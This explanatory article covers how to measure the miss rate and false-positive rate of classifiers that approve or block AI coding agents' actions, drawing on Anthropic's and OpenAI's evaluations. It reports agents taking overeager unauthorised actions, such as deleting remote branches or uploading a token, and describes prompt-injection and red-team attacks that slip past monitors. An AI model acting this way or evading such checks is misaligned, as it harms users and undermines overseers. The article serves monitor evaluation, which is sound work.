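# Measuring the precision and recall of a classifier that flags risky AI actions

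## What a risk classifier does and which numbers describe it

A risk classifier is a model or program that allows or blocks each action an AI agent proposes before the action runs. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as shell commands, file edits and web requests, using the result of each to choose the next. Coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. Nearly all their actions are harmless, but occasionally an agent deletes the wrong branch or sends a password somewhere it should not go, and the classifier is meant to stop such actions. To measure how well it works, testers run it on actions they already know to be risky or harmless and compute a few rates, of which precision and recall are the best known. These rates are easy to calculate but hard to estimate reliably, mainly because risky actions are rare and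 a tester may have only a few dozen.

### From proposal to execution

A language model can act on a computer only by writing a tool call, a request that names a tool and gives the input for it. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request. Each tool call counts as one action. Any check on the agent takes place after the model writes the request and before the software carries it out.

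In Claude Code's manual mode, the program stops before most commands and asks the user to approve them. In auto mode, a second model "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default. Codex has a similar feature, in which a separate agent reviews any action that needs to leave the sandbox, the restricted area where commands may run freely.

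When the classifier allows an action, the action runs and the agent receives the output. If the classifier blocks it, the agent receives a refusal with a reason, and often finds another approach. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (25 March 2026) is the fullest public account of such a system. It also describes a backstop in which Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

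If the agent joins several commands with `&&`, Anthropic treats the whole chain as one action, and the classifier gives one verdict on it. The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which cleans up and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, with a different build script, it deletes the source code and its history. A classifier that receives only the command has the same input in both cases, so making it stricter or more lenient can't make it right about both.

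### Why the error rates need measuring

The case for replacing the person with a classifier is that people approve almost everything. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the approval rate by itself is weak evidence that people miss dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The gap is large, although Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the comparison, and testers in a purpose-built environment had less to lose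 than developers working on their own code.

A classifier can do better than an inattentive human and still allow many risky actions. These mistakes are harder to notice than wrongly blocked actions. When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the refusal appears in the transcript, the agent has to try something else, and the user may notice and complain. A wrongly allowed action runs without a prompt, and the user may not find out until they discover, for example, that a branch is missing, if they find out at all.

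*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) outlines a typical flow of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and need no review. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After four of the denials Codex continues by a safer path, and after three it stops and asks the user. A person can quickly read the seven denials and decide whether they were justified, but a mistaken approval is hard to find because it looks like the other approvals. Production logs therefore give a team a decent idea of how often its classifier blocks actions it should allow, but almost no idea of how many risky actions it misses. To measure the misses, the team needs actions it already knows to be risky.

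### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose a team takes 1,000 actions from its coding agent's logs, and its engineers go through every one and decide which the classifier should have blocked. They find 10. (The numbers are invented.) They then compare their answers with what the classifier did:

| | Risky | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Allowed | 2 | 978 | 980 |
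| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A risky action, in this usage, is one that the team's labelling policy says should be blocked. Statisticians call the class that a test looks for the "positive" class, and here that means the risky actions, however odd the word sounds. The 12 harmless actions that the classifier blocked are false positives, and the 2 risky ones that it allowed are false negatives. All the usual rates come from dividing one cell or total of this table by another:

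| Rate | What it divides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | risky actions blocked, by all risky actions | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Miss rate | risky actions allowed, by all risky actions | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | harmless actions blocked, by all harmless actions | 12 / 990 = 1.2% |
| Precision | risky actions blocked, by all blocked actions | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Prevalence | risky actions, by all actions | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |

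The miss rate is one minus recall, and many papers call it the false-negative rate, or FNR.

Most confusion about these numbers comes from losing track of the denominator. The false-positive rate of 1.2% and the precision of 40% reflect the same twelve wrong blocks. Among 990 harmless actions, twelve wrong blocks are a minor nuisance, but they are more than half of the 20 blocks the security team reviews that day. The denominator matters for the misses too. The classifier missed two of the ten risky actions, or 20%. Those two make up only 0.2% of the 980 allowed actions, mostly because there were so few risky actions to begin with.

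Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is close to useless here, although people often look at it first. The classifier made 986 correct decisions out of 1,000, for an accuracy of 98.6%. A program that allows everything would be wrong about the 10 risky actions and right about the other 990, so it would score higher, at 99.0%, without catching any risky actions. At a prevalence of 1%, harmless actions make up 99% of the score, and the classifier's 12 false alarms lower its accuracy more than the 8 risky actions it caught raise it.

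A program that blocks every action has a recall of 100%, so testers report recall together with the false-positive rate. Because recall uses only the risky column of the table and the false-positive rate only the harmless one, testers can collect the two kinds of action separately, in whatever quantities are available. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on the prevalence of risky actions in the stream where the classifier will work.

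### Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation took this approach, with separate sets for the two columns. The classifier it tested is the last of three tiers. The first tier allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and any actions permitted by narrow rules the user has added. The second allows edits to files inside the project folder, because version control makes them easy to review. The classifier checks only the remaining actions, which are shell commands, web fetches, external tool calls, subagent launches, and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

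The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, with a long prompt of rules about what to block. Its input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and also the output of tools, because that is where an attacker's planted instructions would arrive. Each judgment then has up to two stages:

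1. The model answers with a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is allow, the action runs.
2. If the answer is block, the model goes over the same input again, this time reasoning step by step before it gives a verdict. That second verdict is final.

Most actions clear the first stage, so the second stage's compute-heavy reasoning runs only occasionally. The pipeline blocks an action only when both stages flag it, so the second stage can cancel blocks but not add them. It will cancel some wrong blocks, which lowers the false-positive rate, and some correct ones, which raises the miss rate.

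Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what a command will affect, and overeager actions, where the agent honestly tries to do the user's task but takes a risky step beyond what the user authorised. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it wrote a command to delete a batch of branches on the remote server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. These actions are hard to catch because nothing in the session looks hostile.

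The evaluation used three datasets. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. It measured the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. The third dataset held 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration (sending private data outside): web requests carrying sensitive data, code pushed to untrusted servers, and credentials placed in web addresses. Many of these attempts were disguised.

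The real set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous during actual work and someone to capture and label the attempt. Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI's internal traffic also contains too few dangerous scenarios, so they measured recall for overeager actions on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of them.

Anthropic reported these results:

| | False-positive rate, real traffic (10,000) | Miss rate, real overeager actions (52) | Miss rate, synthetic exfiltration (1,000) |
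|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 calls count as harmless, the percentages mean that the first stage flagged about 850 of them and the second stage cleared all but about 40 of those. On the synthetic set, 18 attempts got past the first stage and 57 got past the whole pipeline, so the second stage released 39 that the first had caught. On the real set, 17% of 52 is 9 actions. One more or one fewer would change the rate by about two percentage points, which gives some idea of how uncertain it is. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain the figure. It could be an average over several runs, but this is a guess.

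Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it matters more than the 5.7% because it comes from actions agents really attempted. Even the 17% may make the classifier look better than it is, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on its set of real overeager actions and used that set again to decide how much of the transcript to show the classifier. If those were the same 52 cases, as seems likely, the classifier's score comes partly from examples used to develop it.

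In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the force-push (which overwrites a branch's history), deletion or infrastructure change, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push that the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier wrongly applied that approval to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns users that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

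Anthropic acknowledges that whether a 17% miss rate is tolerable depends on what the user was doing before. It is a big improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for someone who read every command carefully.

The article reports neither confidence intervals nor precision. Readers cannot calculate precision from the table, because they would need to know how many calls in the real traffic the classifier was right to block. The article also doesn't explain how the 10,000 calls were labelled, which affects the 0.4% false-positive rate. If Anthropic assumed that all the calls were harmless, it counted every justified block as an error, and the true rate is lower than the one reported. It is also unclear whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which the first two tiers allow automatically. If they do, the rate among actions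 that reach the classifier is higher.

Each of these figures applies only to the set it was measured on. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that they had deliberately written to leave the target or the permitted scope of a task unclear, and found a miss rate of 81.0%. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and do not consider the two results contradictory. Part of the difference also arises because the 81.0% covers the whole permission system, not just the classifier. Of the 253 state-changing actions in their test, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which never went to the classifier. Among the 160 that did, the miss rate was 70.3%.

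## Deciding what counts as risky and labelling the actions

Someone has to sort actions into risky and harmless before anyone can compute a miss rate, and the rate depends heavily on how they sort them. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the auto mode classifier missed most of the risky actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Some of those errors may be disagreements about which actions count as risky, since the benchmark's labels and the classifier's rules came from different people. A team that writes down its own definition of a risky action in advance can at least tell such disagreements from the classifier's mistakes.

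The "clean up old branches" case from Anthropic's incident log shows how detailed a written definition of "risky" has to be. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of them, and tried to delete those. One engineer will say the user asked for exactly this, while another will say the user probably meant the branches on their own laptop.

### Choosing the unit

The unit of labelling is whatever receives a single label. The simplest choice is whatever the classifier gives a single verdict on. In auto mode, that is one tool call, including all commands joined by `&&`. If labellers split a chain into three commands but the classifier gives one verdict on the whole chain, there will be three labels to compare with one verdict.

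Some harm builds up over several actions, though. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step looks fine by itself, but together they leak data. Labellers can still catch this while labelling one action at a time if they read the earlier steps and put the risky label on the step that does the damage, here the email. Similarly, Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the payload when an agent writes it to a file and then runs it.

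Testers can instead label whole sessions. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, counts a session as safe only if every step meets the safety criterion for that case. Session labels are suitable for measuring whether a job ended in harm, but they are a poor way to score a classifier that judges each action separately. Suppose testers count a risky session as caught if the classifier blocks any action in it. A program that blocks 5% of actions at random would then catch 64% of risky 20-action sessions, even though it can't tell risky actions from harmless ones.

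In the branch case, listing the branches and deleting them are separate tool calls. The listing is harmless, and the disagreement is about the deletion.

### Writing the policy

A labelling policy is a written rule clear enough that two people applying it separately will mostly agree. It has to cover what an action would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the user authorised it.

The rule about consequences should describe effects, because agents can produce the same effect in many ways. In Ji and colleagues' cleanup tasks, the agents often edited state files directly when the command-line tool they expected was missing, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the risky actions. Labellers working from a list of dangerous commands would label those edits harmless, so any that the classifier failed to flag would not count as misses.

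Published rule sets are a decent starting point. Anthropic's default set has more than twenty block rules in four groups: destroying or exfiltrating data, weakening security (by disabling logging, for example), trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation page for the reviewing agent in Codex, has a similar but shorter list covering leaks of private data, probing for credentials, broad weakening of security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Anthropic also writes down exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. Labellers need these too, or they will disagree about routine installs. They also need to know which servers and code repositories count as inside the company, so that they can tell whether an upload is a leak.

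*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) varies six factors that make a useful checklist for judging how bad an effect is: the harm in the action's direct output, the number of people or systems it touches, how vulnerable those are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can intercept the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can restore things afterwards. The last factor needs to be judged by what people can do in practice. For example, a colleague with a recent copy can restore a deleted branch if they notice in time, but nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

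Authorisation is the part that labellers find hardest, and Anthropic's rule for its classifier is strict. Whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't cover a batch delete, and "can we fix this?" is a question and gives no permission to act. How much authorisation an action needs depends on its severity. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes a reviewer that can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has authorised them sufficiently. For a few effects no permission is enough: Anthropic has a category of "hard denies", including data exfiltration, which the classifier should never approve. A simple policy along these lines might be:

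| Effect of the action | User named the action and its target | User gave only a general goal |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or easily undone | Harmless | Harmless |
| Serious or hard to undo | Harmless | Risky |
| Sends private data outside the company | Risky | Risky |

"Clean up old branches" is a general goal, so the label for the deletion depends on whether its effect is serious. If the user had written "delete the merged branches on the server" and the agent had deleted exactly those, the label would be "harmless".

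This table should leave out the agent's motive. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous (overeagerness, an honest mistake, planted instructions, and goals of its own), and the right response to all four is to block the action. Labellers can still record the reason in a separate column so the team can later report recall for each one.

### Fixing the severity cut-off

Labellers need a numeric scale, or at least some fixed examples, to judge which actions are serious. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using a severity scale from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A model graded sessions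 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged. It found a harmful action rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. The comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the choice of 7. Other teams can run the same check if their labellers record severity scores and the yes-or-no labels are computed from those scores.

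On Anthropic's scale, deleting a colleague's unmerged work from a shared server is perhaps a 5. With a cut-off of 7, the deletion counts as harmless, so a classifier that blocks it makes a false positive and one that allows it is correct. With a cut-off of 4, the deletion counts as risky, so blocking it is correct and allowing it is a miss. Neither cut-off is wrong in itself, but the team has to choose one before it sees the classifier's decisions. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide that the misses weren't so serious.

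### What the labellers see

Labellers need the user's messages to judge whether an action was authorised. Anthropic's classifier had the same problem when it lacked those messages. A version that received only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate of the variants Anthropic tried, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

It is less obvious whether labellers should have more information than the classifier. Auto mode's classifier receives no tool output, so in the branch case it never receives the list of branches that came back. The Codex reviewer does receive relevant tool output and can run read-only checks. If labellers work only from the classifier's input, the test measures how well the classifier judged the evidence it had. If they can also look at the repository, the test measures how well the user was protected. The user loses the same files whether the classifier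 lacked the evidence or misread it, so the main label should take the repository into account. A second field can record whether a person could have reached that label from the classifier's input alone. This separates the misses that a better prompt might fix from those that need a different input.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how large the second group can get. They built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a "safe twin" with the same request and command, changing only the code inside the tool that the command runs, so the labels are right by construction. An approving model that was given only the command blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. Giving it the full dialogue reduced the harm but raised that figure to 61.8%. When it also received a report of what the command had done in a trial run, it blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only 1.0% of the twins.

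The fuller view brings in hindsight. A labeller who learns that every branch the agent deleted had been abandoned years ago will be lenient. A workable rule is to judge the action only on facts that someone could have checked when the agent proposed it. Anthropic's own rule for the branch case is stricter and would block the deletion simply because the request was vague, the action was destructive, and the user may have meant only local branches.

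Labellers should not see the classifier's verdict, because seeing it would bias them towards agreeing. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing office work, hides both the verdict and the builders' intended labels from its annotators. When the risk depends on earlier steps, annotators get those steps and the user's intent. Otherwise, they get only the action and the policies. This saves reading time, but someone has to know in advance which actions can be judged without the extra context.

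Notes on what the user authorised belong in the label file, not in the session. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures overeager actions on ordinary tasks, warns that stating the permitted scope in the prompt changes the agent's task from inferring a boundary to matching text. A classifier that reads the same prompt would also be given the boundary it should have to infer.

### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

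Two people should label every action independently, before they discuss any of them. The share of labels on which they agree is easy to compute and, for rare events, nearly meaningless. Suppose two engineers, A and B, label the same 100 actions:

| | B: risky | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: risky | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A: harmless | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 94 of the 100. But they would have agreed on most of them anyway, because both call nearly everything harmless. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts the part due to chance:

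kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate of "risky" labels. A calls 8% of actions risky and B calls 10%, so by chance they would both say risky 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% of the time and both say harmless 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of the time, or 83.6% in total. Their observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

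Suppose instead that A and B each mark three actions as risky and never pick the same one. They still agree on 94 of the 100, but kappa drops to −0.03. They have no common idea of what risky means, and raw agreement doesn't show it. The 98.6% agreement on misuse of tools that *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports for its human annotators is therefore hard to interpret, since two people who each flagged 0.7% of cases, always different ones, would reach the same agreement. Its figures for the riskiness of tool calls, on a scale from 0 to 3, are more informative. Exact agreement was 91.5%, and it rose only to 91.7% when scores one step apart also counted as agreement, so when annotators disagreed, they were almost always at least two steps apart.

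Published kappas for this kind of labelling tend to be respectable but not close to 1. *Overeager Coding Agents* reports 0.73 from relabelling 50 cases, though a kappa based on so few cases is uncertain. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, had two experts label 198 outputs and reports 95% confidence intervals for kappa of 0.69 to 0.87 on 158 representative cases and 0.57 to 0.91 on 40 borderline ones. The raw count of overlapping risky labels is also worth reporting. In the table above, at least one engineer marked 12 actions as risky and both marked 6, which shows the disagreement about risky actions more clearly than the 94% agreement rate does.

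After measuring agreement, the team resolves the labellers' disagreements. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a third expert resolved them, and the study computed agreement from the original labels so that the revised ones couldn't inflate it.

In the branch case, suppose the agent's pattern matched 14 branches, 3 of which held a colleague's unmerged work. A labels the deletion risky because the user never mentioned the server. B labels it harmless because the user asked for a cleanup and the colleague could restore the branches from a local copy. The third engineer checks the policy. The user gave only a general goal, and the severity is 5 because the labellers can't assume that the colleague has a copy. That is above the cut-off of 4, so the engineer labels the deletion risky. The engineer then adds a line to the policy saying that a request to tidy up covers the user's own local files and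 nothing shared, and the next such case takes a minute to label.

Another option is to drop the disputed cases, but this can inflate recall. *LPS-Bench* dropped them when it checked its automatic judge. Two people disagreed on 6 of 216 sessions, and the judge matched the human label on 202 of the other 210, or 96.2%. The effect was small, because the judge would have scored 93.5% even if it had been wrong on all six. The effect can be larger in a small set of risky actions. If a classifier blocks 36 of 40 clear cases and 4 of 10 disputed ones, its recall is 90% without the disputed cases and 80% with them. Such a gap is likely in practice, because Anthropic found that most of the misses it examined depended on whether the user had consented, and people disagree about consent too.

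### OpenAI's evaluation of Auto-review

OpenAI took a different route to its labels when it evaluated Auto-review in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues used existing user approvals as the reference for harmless actions, and mostly synthetic cases for risky ones. The reviewing agent ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. They report these results:

| Measure | What OpenAI scored it on | Result |
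|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, requests to leave the sandbox | Requests that users had approved, from internal sessions in March 2026 | 99.1% |
| Approval rate, all actions | Internal use, including actions that needed no review | 99.93% |
| Recall, overeager actions | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Recall, prompt injection | Synthetic cases of remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside servers | 99.3% |
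| Recall, prompt injection, all categories | The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| Recall, MonitoringBench (hard version) | Whole sessions, caught if the reviewer would reject any action | 96.1% |

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a web page or file so that an agent that reads them works for the attacker. The article doesn't say how many examples each set contains, so readers can't calculate how uncertain these figures are. The MonitoringBench result should also be treated separately, because the reviewer gets credit for rejecting any step in a session, even a harmless one.

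Treating 99.1% approval as a false-positive rate of 0.9% assumes that every request a user approved was harmless. Approvals are weak labels, since most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved even a clearly dangerous command. Trębacz and colleagues say they built Auto-review partly because users approve commands without fully understanding them. An approval also reflects what one user is willing to risk, which may include a colleague's branches.

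If users approved 1,000 requests but should have refused 10 of them, a perfect reviewer would deny those 10 and get an approval rate of 99.0%, while a reviewer that approves everything would get 100%. OpenAI's 99.1% could come from nine wrong denials per thousand or from nine correct ones, and a person would have to read the denied requests to find out. The figure is still decent evidence that Auto-review rarely blocks actions that users would approve, which is how OpenAI presents it.

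The two prompt-injection figures show how the severity cut-off affects recall. Recall is 99.3% on three kinds of attack and 90.2% when deletions and tampering are added. If those two categories made up two fifths of the cases, recall on them alone was only about 77%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. They may well be right, in which case the labels were wrong to include actions that the policy would permit. But rechecking only the misses can only raise recall. Some of the attacks that the reviewer denied were probably just as minor, and they still count as successes. A fair correction would apply the cut-off to every case, without looking at the verdicts.

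### What wrong labels do to recall

Of Anthropic's 52 risky actions, the classifier blocked 43 and missed 9, a recall of 82.7%. Relabelling one of the misses as harmless raises recall to 43 out of 51, or 84.3%, and relabelling four raises it to 43 out of 48, or almost 90%. Relabelling a blocked action as harmless lowers recall only slightly, to 42 out of 51, or 82.4%. Recall is therefore most sensitive to the labels on the missed actions, which are also the labels people are most likely to dispute.

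Reading 10,000 actions is tedious, so teams are inclined to have a language model label large sets. This creates a different problem, because the model's wrong labels can outnumber the risky actions. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions are risky. If the model finds all 10 but also wrongly marks 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions as risky, the set will appear to contain about 110 risky actions.

Suppose also that the classifier under test blocks 8 of the 10 actions that are really risky, a recall of 80%, and 1% of harmless actions. It will block about 1 of the 100 harmless actions mislabelled as risky, so it appears to catch 9 of the 110 actions labelled risky, a recall of about 8%. The drop from 80% comes from labelling errors, even though the labelling model is 99% accurate.

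This calculation assumes that the two models make mistakes independently, so that the classifier is no more likely to block a mislabelled harmless action than any other harmless action. But both models may well mistake the same harmless commands for risky ones. If the classifier blocked 80 of the 100 mislabelled actions, it would appear to catch 88 of 110, and its apparent recall would coincidentally be 80% again. Shared errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, fixed rules assigned 85% of the labels and a language model assigned the rest. The monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested tracks risk with the same kind of pipeline. The rules are based on which tool the agent used and cannot determine whether an email's contents were safe to send. The monitor's 94.7% detection rate therefore partly measures its agreement with its own rules.

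### Correcting for a labelling model's errors

If the team knows how often the labelling model is wrong, it can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs the labelling model's sensitivity (the share of truly risky actions that it marks as risky) and its specificity (the share of truly harmless actions that it marks as harmless). The share of actions that the model marks as risky is made up of correct marks and false ones:

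marked share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the marked share is 1.1%, the specificity is 99% and the sensitivity is 100%. The formula gives (0.011 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.99, which is 0.1%, or the 10 actions that are actually risky. To correct recall, the team applies the formula separately to the blocked and allowed actions, then divides the corrected number of risky actions blocked by the corrected total number of risky actions. This works only if the labelling model is equally accurate in both groups, which is the independence assumption again.

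Sensitivity and specificity come from a calibration set, a sample labelled by hand. The correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this denominator J and points out that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². Other things equal, a labelling model with a J of 0.3 produces nine times the variance of one with a J of 0.9. When J is 0, the model's labels are unrelated to the truth, and the formula divides by zero.

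Fiedler's tests also show that a judge's J can depend on which model it grades. One judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions but 0.09 on another's, where the confidence interval included zero. A team that calibrates its labelling model on one agent's actions should check it again before using it to label another agent's actions.

For rare actions, the correction can fail even when J is close to 1, because nearly all the marks are false and the formula has to subtract them. Suppose the true specificity in the example is 99%. The corrected number of risky actions drops from 10 to 0 if the calibration set gives an estimate of 98.9%, and doubles to 20 if the estimate is 99.1%. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require labelling about 38,000 harmless actions by hand, nearly four times the 10,000 that the model was meant to save people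 from reading. A specificity of 99% is also optimistic, since the automatic auditor in *LatentRiskBench* had only 88% against the majority label of human annotators. On these 10,000 actions, that would mean about 1,200 false marks.

When risky actions are this rare, it takes much less work for people to read the 110 actions that the model marked. This removes the false positives without any formula, but it doesn't find the risky actions that the model failed to mark.

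## Collecting risky and harmless actions to test on

A random sample of everything an agent does would include risky actions that all the models and people overlooked, but it would have to be very large. Suppose one action in 10,000 is risky. To find 100 risky actions, a team would have to label about a million. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of work for one person. Finding 52 risky actions, the number of real cases Anthropic used, would take about 520,000 labels. A sample of 10,000 would contain one risky action on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

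A team can reduce the labeling by reading only the actions that reach the classifier. In the Codex flow that Trębacz and colleagues outline, 720 of every 10,000 actions reach it, so finding 100 risky actions would take about 72,000 labels if all the risky ones were among those 720. The test set would miss any risky actions among the other 9,280, and the team wouldn't know how many it had missed.

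Harmless actions are easy to collect, because a random sample of traffic contains almost nothing else. Teams therefore tend to take their harmless actions from ordinary traffic and their risky ones from wherever they can find them. Where they look affects what they find:

| Source of risky actions | What it over-represents | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a user denied | Commands that look alarming in a prompt | Risky commands that look routine |
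| Actions flagged afterwards | Damage that someone noticed | Damage nobody traced to the agent |
| Incident logs | Serious harm that existing checks let through | Minor harm and near misses |
| The classifier's own blocks | Risks this classifier recognises | Its misses |
| Red-team attempts | Deliberate attacks | Honest mistakes |
| Synthetic cases | Risks the writers thought of | The oddities of real projects |
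| Public benchmarks | Another group's idea of risk | The team's own tools and rules |

### Risky actions that people noticed

Commands that look dangerous to a person probably look dangerous to a classifier too. If so, a set built from users' denials will be easier than the full range of risky actions. The August 2026 study with 1,053 paid testers allows a rough check, because Anthropic reports how the testers' decisions and the classifier's overlapped. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

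| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 4.2% |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 12.1% |
| All commands | 937 | 116 | 11.0% |

A team that knew only about the refused commands would have reported a miss rate of 4.2%, but the rate over all the commands was 11.0%. The article doesn't report how many different commands the study used, so a few of them could account for much of the gap. The commands were all meant to be clearly dangerous, and the gap may be larger for risks that are harder to spot.

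Denials also come disproportionately from the start of a session. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A set of denials will therefore contain few risky actions from late in a long job, even though long unattended jobs are a main reason to use a classifier.

The 17% miss rate on Anthropic's 52 cases may have the same bias, since those cases also came from denials and later flags. The later flags probably help, because they can include actions a user approved without reading. But the cases can't include risky actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may well do worse on those.

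### Risky actions that the classifier found

The bias is stronger when the classifier itself supplies the examples. Suppose an agent attempts 100 risky actions and the classifier blocks 80 of them. The team reviews every block and correctly labels all 80 as risky. The other 20 run, and users report 5 of them. The team now knows of 85 risky actions, 80 of which the classifier blocked, so recall appears to be 94% when it is actually 80%.

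If *r* is the true recall and *d* is the share of misses that come to light, then

apparent recall = r / (r + (1 − r) × d)

A classifier that catches half of all risky actions will appear to catch 91% of them if one in ten of its misses is found, and 100% if none are. Collecting for longer doesn't help, because the set grows but the share of misses that are found stays the same. Using another model to find the examples reduces the bias only as far as the two models miss different actions, and an older version of the same classifier will probably miss many of the same ones.

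Incident logs can have the opposite bias. If the classifier was running when an incident happened, it must have allowed the action (or never received it), so a log from that period contains only misses and gives a recall of zero. Logs from before the classifier was switched on don't have this problem. In Anthropic's log, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to run migrations on a production database. These cases are useful because agents really attempted them, but the log includes only those that somebody thought worth writing up.

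### Attacks and synthetic cases

Red teams can produce risky actions on demand, but they look for weaknesses, so their successful attacks don't represent risky actions in general. If a test set contains only attacks that got past a classifier, that classifier's recall on the set is zero, and almost any change to the classifier will look like an improvement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

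Attack tests can also have a misleading denominator. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Recall has to be calculated over the risky actions that agents proposed, and most of these attacks never led to one, so the result is almost no evidence about the classifier's recall.

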